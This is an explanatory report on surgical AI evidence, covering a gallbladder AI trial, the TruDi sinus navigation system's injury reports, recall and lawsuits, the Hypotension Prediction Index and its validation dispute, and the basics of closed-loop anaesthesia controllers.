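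The Toronto trial should at least show whether AI changes how surgeons behave in real operations. Veeva's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a plan to enroll 10 surgeons and 50 patients and randomly assign the surgeons to work with or without AI. Experts who do not know which group a video came from will judge whether the surgeon achieved the critical view. The trial was expected to finish in July 2026, according to its registration. With so few surgeons, one or two unusually careful ones could change the result.

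Even a clear success in Toronto would not show whether AI reduces major bile duct injuries, because they are too rare for a trial of that size to detect a change. A trial would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.3% to 0.15%. The critical view is therefore used as a substitute for injuries, much as the adenoma detection rate is for cancers. It is a reasonable substitute, but it could mislead if AI helped surgeons achieve the view mostly in easy operations, where they were unlikely to injure the duct anyway.

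Hospitals have started using similar programs without waiting for such evidence. In summer 2026, according to LBC's *London patient becomes first in the world to undergo AI-assisted brain surgery*, surgeons at St Mark's, a bowel hospital in London, began using a colour-coding tool called Eureka outside research. It can show connective tissue in turquoise and nerves in green. In *Eureka moment for surgeon*, published by LNWH, the hospital's NHS trust, the surgeon Kapil Sahnan compares the tool to having an "extra arm". His enthusiasm suggests that the display is pleasant to use, but it is little evidence of whether patients do better.

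For now, Cosma and colleagues think the evidence supports using gallbladder AI for teaching, record-keeping and quality checks. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026) studied record-keeping at a Tel Aviv hospital where a program automatically analyses videos of gallbladder operations. They compared the program's record of the critical view with surgeons' written reports, judging both against expert review of the videos. A mistake in such a record can mislead later readers but cannot affect cuts the surgeon has already made.

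### Smoke, blood and delay

Cosma and colleagues list several conditions that can make a program less accurate, including smoke from instruments that cut with heat, blood on the tissue or lens, inflammation, stretched or hidden tissue, and a different camera from the one used in training. Developers have also trained and tested these programs mostly on easier operations. Smoke, bleeding, inflammation and unusual anatomy mislead surgeons too, so a program is likely to be least reliable in the operations where surgeons most need help. When a duct is obscured, the surgeon and the program may well make the same mistake.

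Delay can also put the colours in the wrong place. If the camera moves across the tissue at 10 millimetres a second and the colours arrive a fifth of a second late, they appear 2 millimetres from where they belong. The London team processes the video on a computer in the operating room, partly because hospital internet can be unreliable. The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation* (2026) identifies the computer as an Nvidia Clara IGX. The registered trial will measure the delay, the stability of the output and any distraction to the surgeon. Programs that track the position of instruments can make further errors, which the section on the TruDi navigation system covers.

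Extra information also takes effort to absorb. In the London simulation, surgeons rated their workload on a standard questionnaire at 26.4 with the AI and 22.3 without it, even though their technique improved with the AI. Some of the increase may be due to unfamiliarity, which would fade with practice. But in a long or difficult operation, the surgeon may have little attention to spare.

### What to show when the program is unsure

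The simplest protection is to show the program's output on a separate screen, so that the surgeon still has a clear view on the main one if the program freezes or colours the wrong area. But to consult the second screen, the surgeon has to look away from the instruments, then find the same spot again on the main screen.

Leaving the display off until the surgeon presses a pedal reduces distraction further and lets the surgeon hide it when it is obviously wrong. But the display then helps only surgeons who already have doubts. In the typical bile duct injury, the surgeon has mistaken one duct for another and sees no reason to press the pedal. A display that is always on could reveal that mistake, but it would also cause more distraction and more false warnings.

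Showing the program's confidence helps if the figure is *calibrated*, meaning predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A program that is well calibrated on ordinary operations can still give a wrong answer with high confidence when it meets a rare arrangement of ducts absent from its training videos. The surgeon should therefore treat low confidence as a warning but not rely on high confidence alone when deciding whether to cut.

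A program could also stop marking the image when its confidence falls below a set level. This avoids showing a bad guess, but an area with no red on it may look safe. The display would need to show that it has no reliable reading, perhaps by greying out the affected part of the image. The designer must also choose a level that doesn't remove the markings throughout difficult operations but does remove them when they are unreliable.

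The most promising compromise for gallbladder surgery may be a check at a fixed moment. Cosma and colleagues suggest that AI could prompt the surgeon to pause and confirm the critical view of safety. If the prompt came just before the surgeon cut the cystic duct, it could reach even a surgeon who felt sure of the anatomy, without demanding attention throughout the operation. A false alarm would take only a few seconds, and a surgeon who had mistaken another duct for the cystic duct would not yet have cut it.

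## The TruDi sinus navigation system and its injury reports

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head. It displays the tip on a scan made before the operation, whereas the programs in the previous section mark up live video. TruDi doesn't steer or cut, so the surgeon stays in the loop throughout. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched it in 2018 and added machine learning in 2021. Since then the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving TruDi, and two patients who had strokes have sued. No court or regulator is known to have found that the AI caused an injury.

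### Matching the scan to the patient

The FDA's 2023 clearance summary for TruDi, republished by Innolitics, describes how the system tracks instruments. A pad generates a magnetic field around the patient's head, and the field induces a current in a small sensor at the instrument's tip. The system uses that current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. A tracker fixed to the forehead corrects for head movements.

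The system then works out where that position lies on the scan. In this step, called *registration*, someone first runs a probe over the patient's face to collect a few hundred points. The software looks for the rotation R and shift t that best fit those points to the skin surface on the scan. It then converts each measured tip position x into the scan position Rx + t and draws an icon there. The *target registration error* is the distance between the icon and the tip's true position on the scan.

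A good fit on the face does not guarantee a small error deep inside the head. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, a point 80 millimetres from the axis moves by 1.4 millimetres. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* warns about this lever effect, and adds that a low calculated error does not always mean the anatomy matches.

Small navigation errors matter because the sinuses are close to major arteries and the brain. The carotid arteries run beside the sphenoid sinus, the deepest one, behind bone that can be very thin. Another thin plate of bone separates the ethmoid sinuses from the brain, and an instrument that breaks through it can make the fluid around the brain leak. *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration* puts the accuracy needed for skull base surgery at under 1 millimetre, but cites clinical results from 0.5 to 2.77 millimetres.

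TruDi's specification allows an error of 2 millimetres, measured as a root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to large errors). If errors were equally likely in all directions and followed a bell curve, a system that just met this specification would be off by more than 3 millimetres about 8% of the time. TruDi did better in the company's tests, with an average error of 1.2 millimetres in a simulated operation. The FDA did not require tests on patients for the 2023 version.

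In *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024) measured TruDi's accuracy in 20 real operations. The surgeon rested the instrument against bone and saved a snapshot, and the researchers later measured how far the displayed tip was from the nearest bone on the scan. The average error was 0.93 millimetres, and 80% of the 98 measurements were 1 millimetre or less. Some reached 3 millimetres, twice what the researchers consider acceptable. The method could miss some errors, because a tip displayed too far along the same wall would still appear to touch bone.

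The average error was 0.81 millimetres when a senior surgeon did the registration and 1.5 millimetres when a trainee did. In the sphenoid sinus, the trainees' average was 1.8 millimetres, though this comes from only a few measurements. Senior surgeons did 82% of the registrations in the study, but Martin Citardi, one of the researchers, says in UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) that the least experienced person in the room often does the registration. If so, everyday accuracy may be worse than in the study.

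### What the machine learning was for

Acclarent's launch statement, reprinted in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, describes two new functions. TruSeg labels structures on the scan, such as the eyes and brain, and alerts the surgeon when an instrument comes close to one. TruPath calculates the shortest path that reaches a target without crossing bone.

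As Acclarent describes them, neither function calculates the instrument's position. The magnetic tracking and registration, which TruDi had from the start, still do that. A labelling error could still cause harm, for instance if a structure is drawn too small and the alert comes late. But most of the injury reports allege that the system got the instrument's position wrong, which is a different fault.

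The AI could still have contributed indirectly. Engineers may break older code when they add a feature, and surgeons may check a display less carefully when its maker advertises it as intelligent. There is no public evidence that TruSeg or TruPath caused either problem.

### The reports and the recall

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation into TruDi and other AI devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In roughly TruDi's first three years, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After AI was added to the device, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

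According to these later reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi had allegedly shown surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. The FDA has not confirmed the reports. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says they show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

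In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using TruDi with certain curettes (scraping instruments) until they had installed new software. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), a software update had made the system show the curette's tip in the wrong place, which could lead to damage to the skull base or impaired vision. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change". The update created the kind of error that the injury reports describe, but the recall notice doesn't mention AI or say that anyone was hurt.

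### The two lawsuits

Both patients had a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon widens the opening of a sinus by inflating a small balloon in it. Marc Dean performed both operations in Texas. He had been a consultant to Acclarent since 2014, and the company paid him more than $550,000 through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

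Erin Ralph had surgery on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a clot that caused her stroke. Her lawyer told a judge that Dean's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. If so, having a human in the loop did not help, because Dean saw no reason to stop.

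Before suing, Ralph tried to question an Acclarent representative under oath to find out whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defective device. A trial court allowed this, but an appeals court reversed the decision in June 2024 because she had not shown why she needed the testimony before filing a suit. The opinion in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) does not address whether TruDi was defective. Ralph then sued in Dallas County, and in January 2025 her lawyers asked the court to order Dean, who is not a party to that suit, to hand over evidence.

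AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) dates Donna Fernihough's operation to 19 May 2023. In a federal suit, she alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day. She also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, ignored a warning from Dean about unresolved problems, and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent was measuring. Labeling only 80% of arteries correctly would be dangerous, but an 80% overlap with a surgeon's outline might be quite good.

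Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Both cases were ongoing in February 2026, and apparently no ruling or settlement has been reported since. The curette recall does not obviously help either patient's case, because both had balloon procedures. Because the same surgeon treated both patients, the two cases alone are not enough to distinguish a fault in TruDi from a problem with how it was set up or used.

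### Why the counts do not give a rate

Reports of problems with TruDi rose from about 2.7 a year before AI was added to at least 25 a year afterward. Judging the risk to a patient requires the number of reports per operation, but nobody has published the number of operations. The FDA's database does not record it either, according to *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices. On its page about the database, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the FDA warns against using reports alone to calculate rates or judge whether they have changed.

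Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations in its first year, and its maker added the AI after three years. The table compares slow and fast growth in use over the next few years, assuming 8 reports before the AI was added and 100 after.

| | Operations grow 20% a year | Operations double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in years 1 to 3 | 3,640 | 7,000 |
| Operations in years 4 to 7 | 9,276 | 120,000 |
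| Reports per 1,000 operations before the AI | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Reports per 1,000 operations after the AI | 10.8 | 0.8 |

The rate of reports rises almost fivefold with slow growth and falls by about a quarter with fast growth. The starting figure of 1,000 does not affect this comparison. The rate stays the same if surgeons did 12.5 times as many operations in the later period as in the earlier one, which would take growth of about 84% a year. That growth would be hard to sustain for seven years, but surgeons may have used TruDi very little in the first years, because it was new and the pandemic interrupted routine surgery in 2020.

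People may also have become more likely to report problems. The 2023 recall notice asked hospitals to report them, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. If staff became five times as likely to report a problem, that alone would account for the increase in the slow-growth example. The third possibility, which could be true alongside the other two, is that TruDi got worse, as it temporarily did when surgeons used it with the recalled curettes.

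To settle the question, researchers would need the number of operations each year, broken down by software version and by whether the surgeon used TruSeg or TruPath. They would also need injury rates for similar operations done with other navigation systems. For individual injuries, the best evidence may be TruDi's own logs. Allen and colleagues explain that the system records everything it does during an operation, and they used these logs to reconstruct where it had displayed the instrument. But the replay software is not on sale, and engineers at Biosense Webster, the company that applied for TruDi's FDA clearance, had to supply the data. An outside investigator would probably need the company's help too.

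### Reports and recalls across AI devices

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 devices that use AI. At least 115 of the reports mention problems with software, algorithms or programming, but these are not confirmed AI failures. Sixteen reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. The company was judging its own product, and the reports alone cannot show whether it was right.

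Many reports contain too little information to investigate. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices. None gave the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, perhaps because those devices had unusually diligent manufacturers. The study's list of product codes does not include TruDi's, so it seems to have missed the TruDi reports. Across all medical devices, nearly 30% of reports over about three years were late or lacked valid dates, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*.

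Recalls are better evidence of a fault than injury reports because a company or the FDA has decided that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

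About 3% of AI devices are recalled within a year, not 43%. The comparison with other devices may also be unfair, because many AI devices have not been on sale long enough to have a late recall.

In that study, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using different methods. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. They had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, as TruDi does, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. These are associations, and more complicated devices may be recalled more often because they have more parts that can fail.

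The FDA also has fewer people to look into such problems. Current and former agency scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for testing these devices were laid off or left after the Trump administration began cutting staff in early 2025. A second unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The US health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting. The cuts came too late to affect the FDA's decisions on TruDi in 2021 or 2023, but they could make it harder to investigate the reports that have arrived since.

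### Inhibitors for a device that only informs

TruDi cannot cut an artery, but it can show a wrong position, so designers could limit when and how it displays positions. The simplest limit would be to show no position when registration is poor. The software could measure how well the points from the probe fit the face on the scan, and make the user start again if the fit is too loose. This would add a few minutes and catch careless registration, but it would miss a registration that fits the face well and is wrong deeper in the head.

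A compulsory landmark check would test accuracy closer to where the surgeon will work. The surgeon would touch a structure that is easy to recognise both through the endoscope and on the scan, and navigation would stay locked until the surgeon confirmed that the two positions matched. Allen and colleagues already advise surgeons to verify accuracy throughout the operation, but a busy surgeon can skip a voluntary check. The surgeon should also repeat the landmark check with each instrument, because in 2023 a check with the registration probe could have passed while the curette's position was still wrong.

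TruDi could also show its margin of error by marking the tip with a circle instead of a point. If the margin is 2 millimetres and the artery appears 1.5 millimetres away, the circle overlaps the artery and the surgeon can see that the tip may already be touching it. But in the sphenoid sinus, the circle might overlap the artery so often that surgeons learn to ignore it. The circle also would not account for a software fault that nobody knew about.

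TruSeg's proximity alert relies on the same calculated position as the display, so an error in that position affects both. If TruDi shows the tip 3 millimetres farther from the artery than it is, the alert will come 3 millimetres late, or not at all. The surgeon's best independent check is the view through the endoscope. But in a balloon sinuplasty, the tip can pass into the sinus and out of view, so the surgeon depends more on the display when it is hardest to check.

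## Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Blood pressure often falls during surgery because anaesthetic drugs widen the blood vessels and the patient may be bleeding. Patients whose mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mmHg have higher rates of kidney injury, heart damage and death afterwards, although it is uncertain whether the low pressure is the cause. An alarm that sounds once the pressure is low seems to achieve little. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022) cites a trial of 1,598 patients in which extra alerts for low systolic pressure did not reduce patients' exposure to it, possibly because the alerts came too late.

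The Hypotension Prediction Index is software meant to give anaesthetists earlier warning of low blood pressure. Edwards Lifesciences developed it, and BD now sells it, advertising predictions up to 15 minutes ahead in *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index Software*. A forecast is harder to check than a position on a scan because, if the anaesthetist gives a drug and the pressure holds, nobody can tell whether it would have fallen without it.

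### From pressure wave to pop-up

Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave through the arteries, and a catheter in the wrist or a cuff on the finger can record it. The software calculates 23 features of the wave's shape and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. Edwards keeps the exact features secret. The higher the score, the more likely the mean pressure is to fall below 65 mmHg and stay there for at least a minute. Users can now choose a different threshold, between 55 and 85 mmHg, according to Innolitics.

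According to Edwards Lifesciences' product brochure, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, the score updates every 20 seconds. If it exceeds 85 on two updates in a row, or reaches 100 once, a warning prompts the anaesthetist to open a second screen that helps identify the cause. The patient may need fluid if the heart is not filling enough, a drug to strengthen the heart's pumping if it is weak, or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows blood vessels, if the vessels are too relaxed.

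The anaesthetist can also do nothing. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index Feature Software* describes the product as an aid used alongside other information, "not intended to independently direct therapy". This keeps a human in the loop, whereas the machines in the next section give the drug themselves.

### Less low pressure, but no clear benefit to patients

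The early trials were small and mostly encouraging. In HYPE, a single-hospital trial published in 2020 with results for 60 patients, those whose anaesthetists used the index had low pressure for a median of 8 minutes, compared with 32.7 minutes for the others. A larger trial that year, by Maheshwari and colleagues, found no difference among 214 patients. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the investigators suspected that anaesthetists had often not acted on the alerts because the warnings were short or the treatment instructions too complicated.

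Later small trials again found a reduction in low blood pressure. One, published in 2025, assigned 75 patients having major face, mouth or throat surgery to three groups. Patients treated with the index had low pressure for 7 minutes, compared with 46 minutes under standard care, according to *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*. But the anaesthetists giving standard care could not see the advanced monitor, so its other measurements may explain part of the difference.

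Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Using the index reduced the time patients spent with low blood pressure by about 20 minutes each. They judged this result to be at high risk of bias, because the anaesthetists knew which patients were in which group and may have watched the pressure more closely. Kidney injury, complications, deaths and time in hospital did not differ significantly between the groups.

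Most of the evidence on kidneys comes from one of those trials, HYT, which took place at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 917 patients. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients treated with the index and 7.0% of those treated without it. Complications occurred in 31.9% of patients with the index and 29.7% without it, and five patients in the index group died within 30 days, compared with four in the other group.

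HYT's range of uncertainty runs from 46% less kidney injury to 49% more, so it rules out neither a useful benefit nor a serious harm. The researchers had optimistically planned for a drop in kidney injury from 10% to 5%. A trial would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. The researchers also did not measure how long patients' pressure was low, so the index may have failed to prevent low pressure, or prevented it without protecting the kidneys.

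A trial in lung surgery suggests that the second explanation is correct. Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients, and those treated with the index had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure. However, 6.7% of them had kidney injury, compared with 4.2% of the others, according to *Year in Review 2025*. These percentages represent five patients and three, so the difference is not evidence of harm, but it doesn't suggest a benefit either.

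Raising blood pressure during surgery may not protect the kidneys much. In *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients*, which followed 697 patients, longer and deeper falls in pressure were associated with more kidney injury. But Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the numbers*, point out that low pressure may partly be a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation. *A sub-study of the POISE-3 randomized trial* (2025) tested keeping the mean pressure above 80 mmHg during surgery and pausing blood pressure medicines around the time of surgery. Kidney injury occurred in 15.1% of those patients and 14.4% of the comparison group.

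In contrast, the INPRESS trial found less organ damage when doctors matched the target to each patient's usual blood pressure. Perhaps pressure matters but 65 mmHg is the wrong target for many people. If so, even a perfect forecast of when pressure will fall below 65 mmHg would be of limited use.

### The readings that were left out

The index's developers trained and tested it on blood pressure readings taken before the pressure fell too low and others taken when no fall was coming. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) describes a flaw in how the developers chose these readings.

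For readings that preceded hypotension, the developers found each episode below 65 mmHg and took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then. For readings not followed by hypotension, they found 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg and took the reading in the middle. This excluded any patient whose pressure was 70 and rose to 80 15 minutes later. In the remaining data, a pressure below 75 was always followed by hypotension.

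Suppose a crude alarm sounds whenever the current pressure is below 75. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 readings, 100 of which come before a fall in pressure. *Sensitivity* is the share of readings before a fall that set off the alarm, and *specificity* is the share of other readings that do not.

| | All readings | Without the low readings that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and the pressure fell too low | 70 | 70 |
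| Alarm, but it did not | 270 | 0 |
| No alarm, but the pressure fell too low | 30 | 30 |
| No alarm, and it did not | 630 | 630 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Specificity | 70% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 21% | 100% |

The alarm looks perfect in the second column only because every reading that set off a false alarm has been removed. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found the same rise in specificity, from about 70% to 100%, in a simulation. Figures from the FDA's 2018 authorisation, republished in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, are suspiciously similar, with specificities of 99.8% and 99.4% in two sets of patients. Surgeons can cause sudden bleeding that can't be predicted from the pressure wave, but that would lower sensitivity rather than specificity. It is hard to believe that a high score is almost never followed by a recovery.

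The selection may also have weakened the index itself. If low pressure always preceded hypotension in the training data, the rest of the wave would have added little to the prediction. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, suggest that the index may have learned almost exclusively from the mean pressure. They cannot inspect the formula because it is secret, but anyone with the data can test whether the index predicts hypotension better than pressure alone.

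### The developers' reply

The developers ran that test in Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. They took more than four million readings from 2,022 patients, including those in the middle range, and checked whether low blood pressure followed each one. Five of the paper's 14 authors were Edwards employees.

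Accuracy here means the *area under the curve*, the chance that a randomly chosen reading before a fall in blood pressure is rated higher risk than one with no fall coming. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For falls within five minutes, the index scored 0.957 with the old method and 0.923 with the new one. Current mean pressure alone, without AI, scored 0.932.

The index does predict low pressure, but apparently no better than the current blood pressure already shown on the monitor. Davies and colleagues object that this comparison is misleading, because any measurement that changes gradually predicts its own near future. A pressure falling to 65 has to pass through 70 first. They show that heart rate predicts itself just as well. This explains why current pressure is such a good predictor, but it gives anaesthetists no reason to prefer the index.

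Their other objections are stronger. Mean pressure is not a direct input to the index, and at a pressure of 75 mmHg the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98. The software therefore did not learn that every pressure below 75 leads to hypotension, though pressure still accounts for 77% of the variation in the index. They also warn that treating everyone whose pressure reaches 72 would cause a lot of unnecessary treatment, because only 18% of those readings were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes.

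That last argument favours the index only if its alarms are right more often. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 91 patients in Amsterdam. An alarm counted as right only if it stayed on until the pressure fell below 65 mmHg.

| Alarm | Share that were right | Average warning |
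|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more | 30.6% | 2.4 minutes |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 27.3% | 2.2 minutes |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds (the pop-up) | 55.6% | 2.6 minutes |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | 50.2% | No different from the pop-up |

Delaying the alarm by 40 seconds improves it far more than replacing pressure with the index does. The delay stops brief dips from setting off the alarm, and both delayed alarms still missed about 1% of falls in pressure or fewer. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, an observational study of 100 patients, also found that plain pressure predicted low blood pressure about as well as the index. But ordinary monitors do not offer the delayed pressure alarm, and Rellum and colleagues caution that nobody has tested it in a trial.

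The average warning time is also only two and a half minutes, much shorter than the advertised 15. That is enough time to check the height of the pressure sensor or prepare a drug, but perhaps not to find a hidden bleed.

### How many alarms are false?

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. If *p* is the share of readings that come before a fall, then:

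Share of alarms that are false = (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

In the developers' new analysis, the index had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 84% for predicting falls in blood pressure within five minutes. The table applies those figures to 1,000 readings.

| Readings that come before a fall | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
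|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 157 | 90% |
| 5% | 44 | 152 | 78% |
| 10% | 87 | 144 | 62% |
| 20% | 174 | 128 | 42% |
| 50% | 435 | 80 | 16% |

In the 5% row, the software catches 44 of the 50 readings that precede a fall, but it also gives false alarms for 152 (16%) of the other 950. With the 65.8% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity in the FDA's figures, there would be about 33 true alarms and 6 false ones, so only 15% of the alarms would be false. A fall in specificity from 99.4% to 84% multiplies the number of false alarms by about 27.

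The same software can therefore seem much more reliable in sicker patients. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* tested it on 41 people in intensive care with COVID-19, who had a median of 21 episodes of low pressure each. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 87%, only slightly better than in the developers' analysis, yet 69% of alarms were correct. A hospital that bought the index because of that result would probably find it less reliable in routine operations.

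These calculations count readings, which come every 20 seconds, rather than separate alarms, so one false alarm lasting three minutes would count nine times. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct predictions, because the anaesthetist treated the patient in time to prevent low blood pressure. Davies and colleagues tried to allow for this by excluding sudden rises in pressure, but they had no record of when patients received drugs. Their results changed little when they included the rises.

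### Treating a fall that never comes

A false alarm does little harm if the anaesthetist looks at the patient and decides to wait. But in the trials, a high score was usually a signal to start treatment. HYT's instructions recommended fluid or drugs whenever the score passed 80. Edwards's pop-up is triggered at 85, so HYT's lower threshold probably produced more false alarms. The anaesthetist could still refuse, but a protocol that recommends treatment weakens the main protection of having a human in the loop.

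In HYT, anaesthetists gave drugs to support the circulation to 89.1% of patients with the index and 76.9% without it. Among patients who received ephedrine, a common vasopressor, the median dose was 30 milligrams with the index and 18 without it. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* describes an earlier trial of 99 patients, in which the index reduced low blood pressure but increased high blood pressure, and patients received more phenylephrine, another vasopressor.

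Unneeded vasopressors could cancel out some of the benefit of preventing low blood pressure. Passos and colleagues explain that these drugs raise pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, which does not necessarily restore a healthy blood supply to the kidneys. Some studies of past operations have linked higher doses to more kidney injury, but patients who need higher doses are often already sicker. In HYT, the extra drugs neither clearly harmed nor clearly protected the kidneys.

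For now, the index makes more sense as a prompt to look for a cause than as a trigger for treatment. An alarm that helps an anaesthetist notice bleeding two minutes earlier could be valuable even if many others are false. To test whether the AI adds anything, researchers could give one group of anaesthetists the index and another a pressure alarm set at 72 mmHg with a 40-second delay. Both groups would have the same second screen and treatment instructions. The researchers would need to measure both drug use and minutes of low pressure.

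## Automatic control of anaesthesia, blood pressure and ventilation

The Hypotension Prediction Index only warns an anaesthetist, whereas a closed-loop controller changes the drug infusion or ventilator settings by itself. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* describes how a team in 1953 made an iron lung adjust itself to the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. In most trials since, controllers have kept the measured variable closer to its target than clinicians did, but it is much less clear that patients are better off.

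### Sensor, controller, pump

Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, divide a closed-loop system into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The controller, usually a program, subtracts the sensor's measurement from the target to get the *error* and calculates a new setting. The actuator, such as an infusion pump or a ventilator, applies that setting.

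A clinician still chose the target in all ten fluid-giving systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed. But a program that recommends a dose can use the same controller as one that delivers it, so a manufacturer can automate delivery by connecting a pump or removing the need for a clinician's approval.

The most common type of controller in almost every industry is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. If *e* is the error, it sets the infusion rate *u* as follows:

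u = P × e + I × ∫ e dt + D × de/dt

P, I and D are gains, which are numbers that engineers choose beforehand. The first term depends on how far the patient is from the target now. The second adds up all past error, so it grows as long as the patient stays below the target. The third depends on how fast the error is changing, which lets the controller react early to a sudden fall.

Suppose the target mean arterial pressure is 75 mmHg, and the patient's pressure is 65 and falling by 2 mmHg a minute. The error is 10, and the past errors add up to 40 mmHg-minutes. With invented gains of P = 0.2, I = 0.05 and D = 0.5, the pump gives norepinephrine at 0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 millilitres an hour. When the pressure is back at 75 and steady, the first and third terms are zero. If the past errors now add up to 80, the second term keeps the infusion running at 4 millilitres an hour. Without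 that term, the pump would stop and the pressure would fall again.

Gains that suit one patient may be wrong for another who is more sensitive to the drug. If the gains are too high or the sensor is slow, the controller keeps adding drug after it has given enough, then cuts back too far. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* mentions a ventilation controller from 1978 that swung back and forth because its blood sensor was slow.

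### Controllers that use a model of the drug

Delay is a bigger problem with anaesthetics, because the pump puts the drug into the blood but it acts in the brain. Billard (2015), in *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, explains the standard way to predict where the drug goes. The model treats the body as three connected tanks. The drug enters and leaves through a central tank, which includes the blood, and also seeps into one tank that fills quickly and another that fills slowly. The concentration in the central tank, C₁, changes like this:

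V₁ × dC₁/dt = infusion rate − CL₁ × C₁ − CL₂ × (C₁ − C₂) − CL₃ × (C₁ − C₃)

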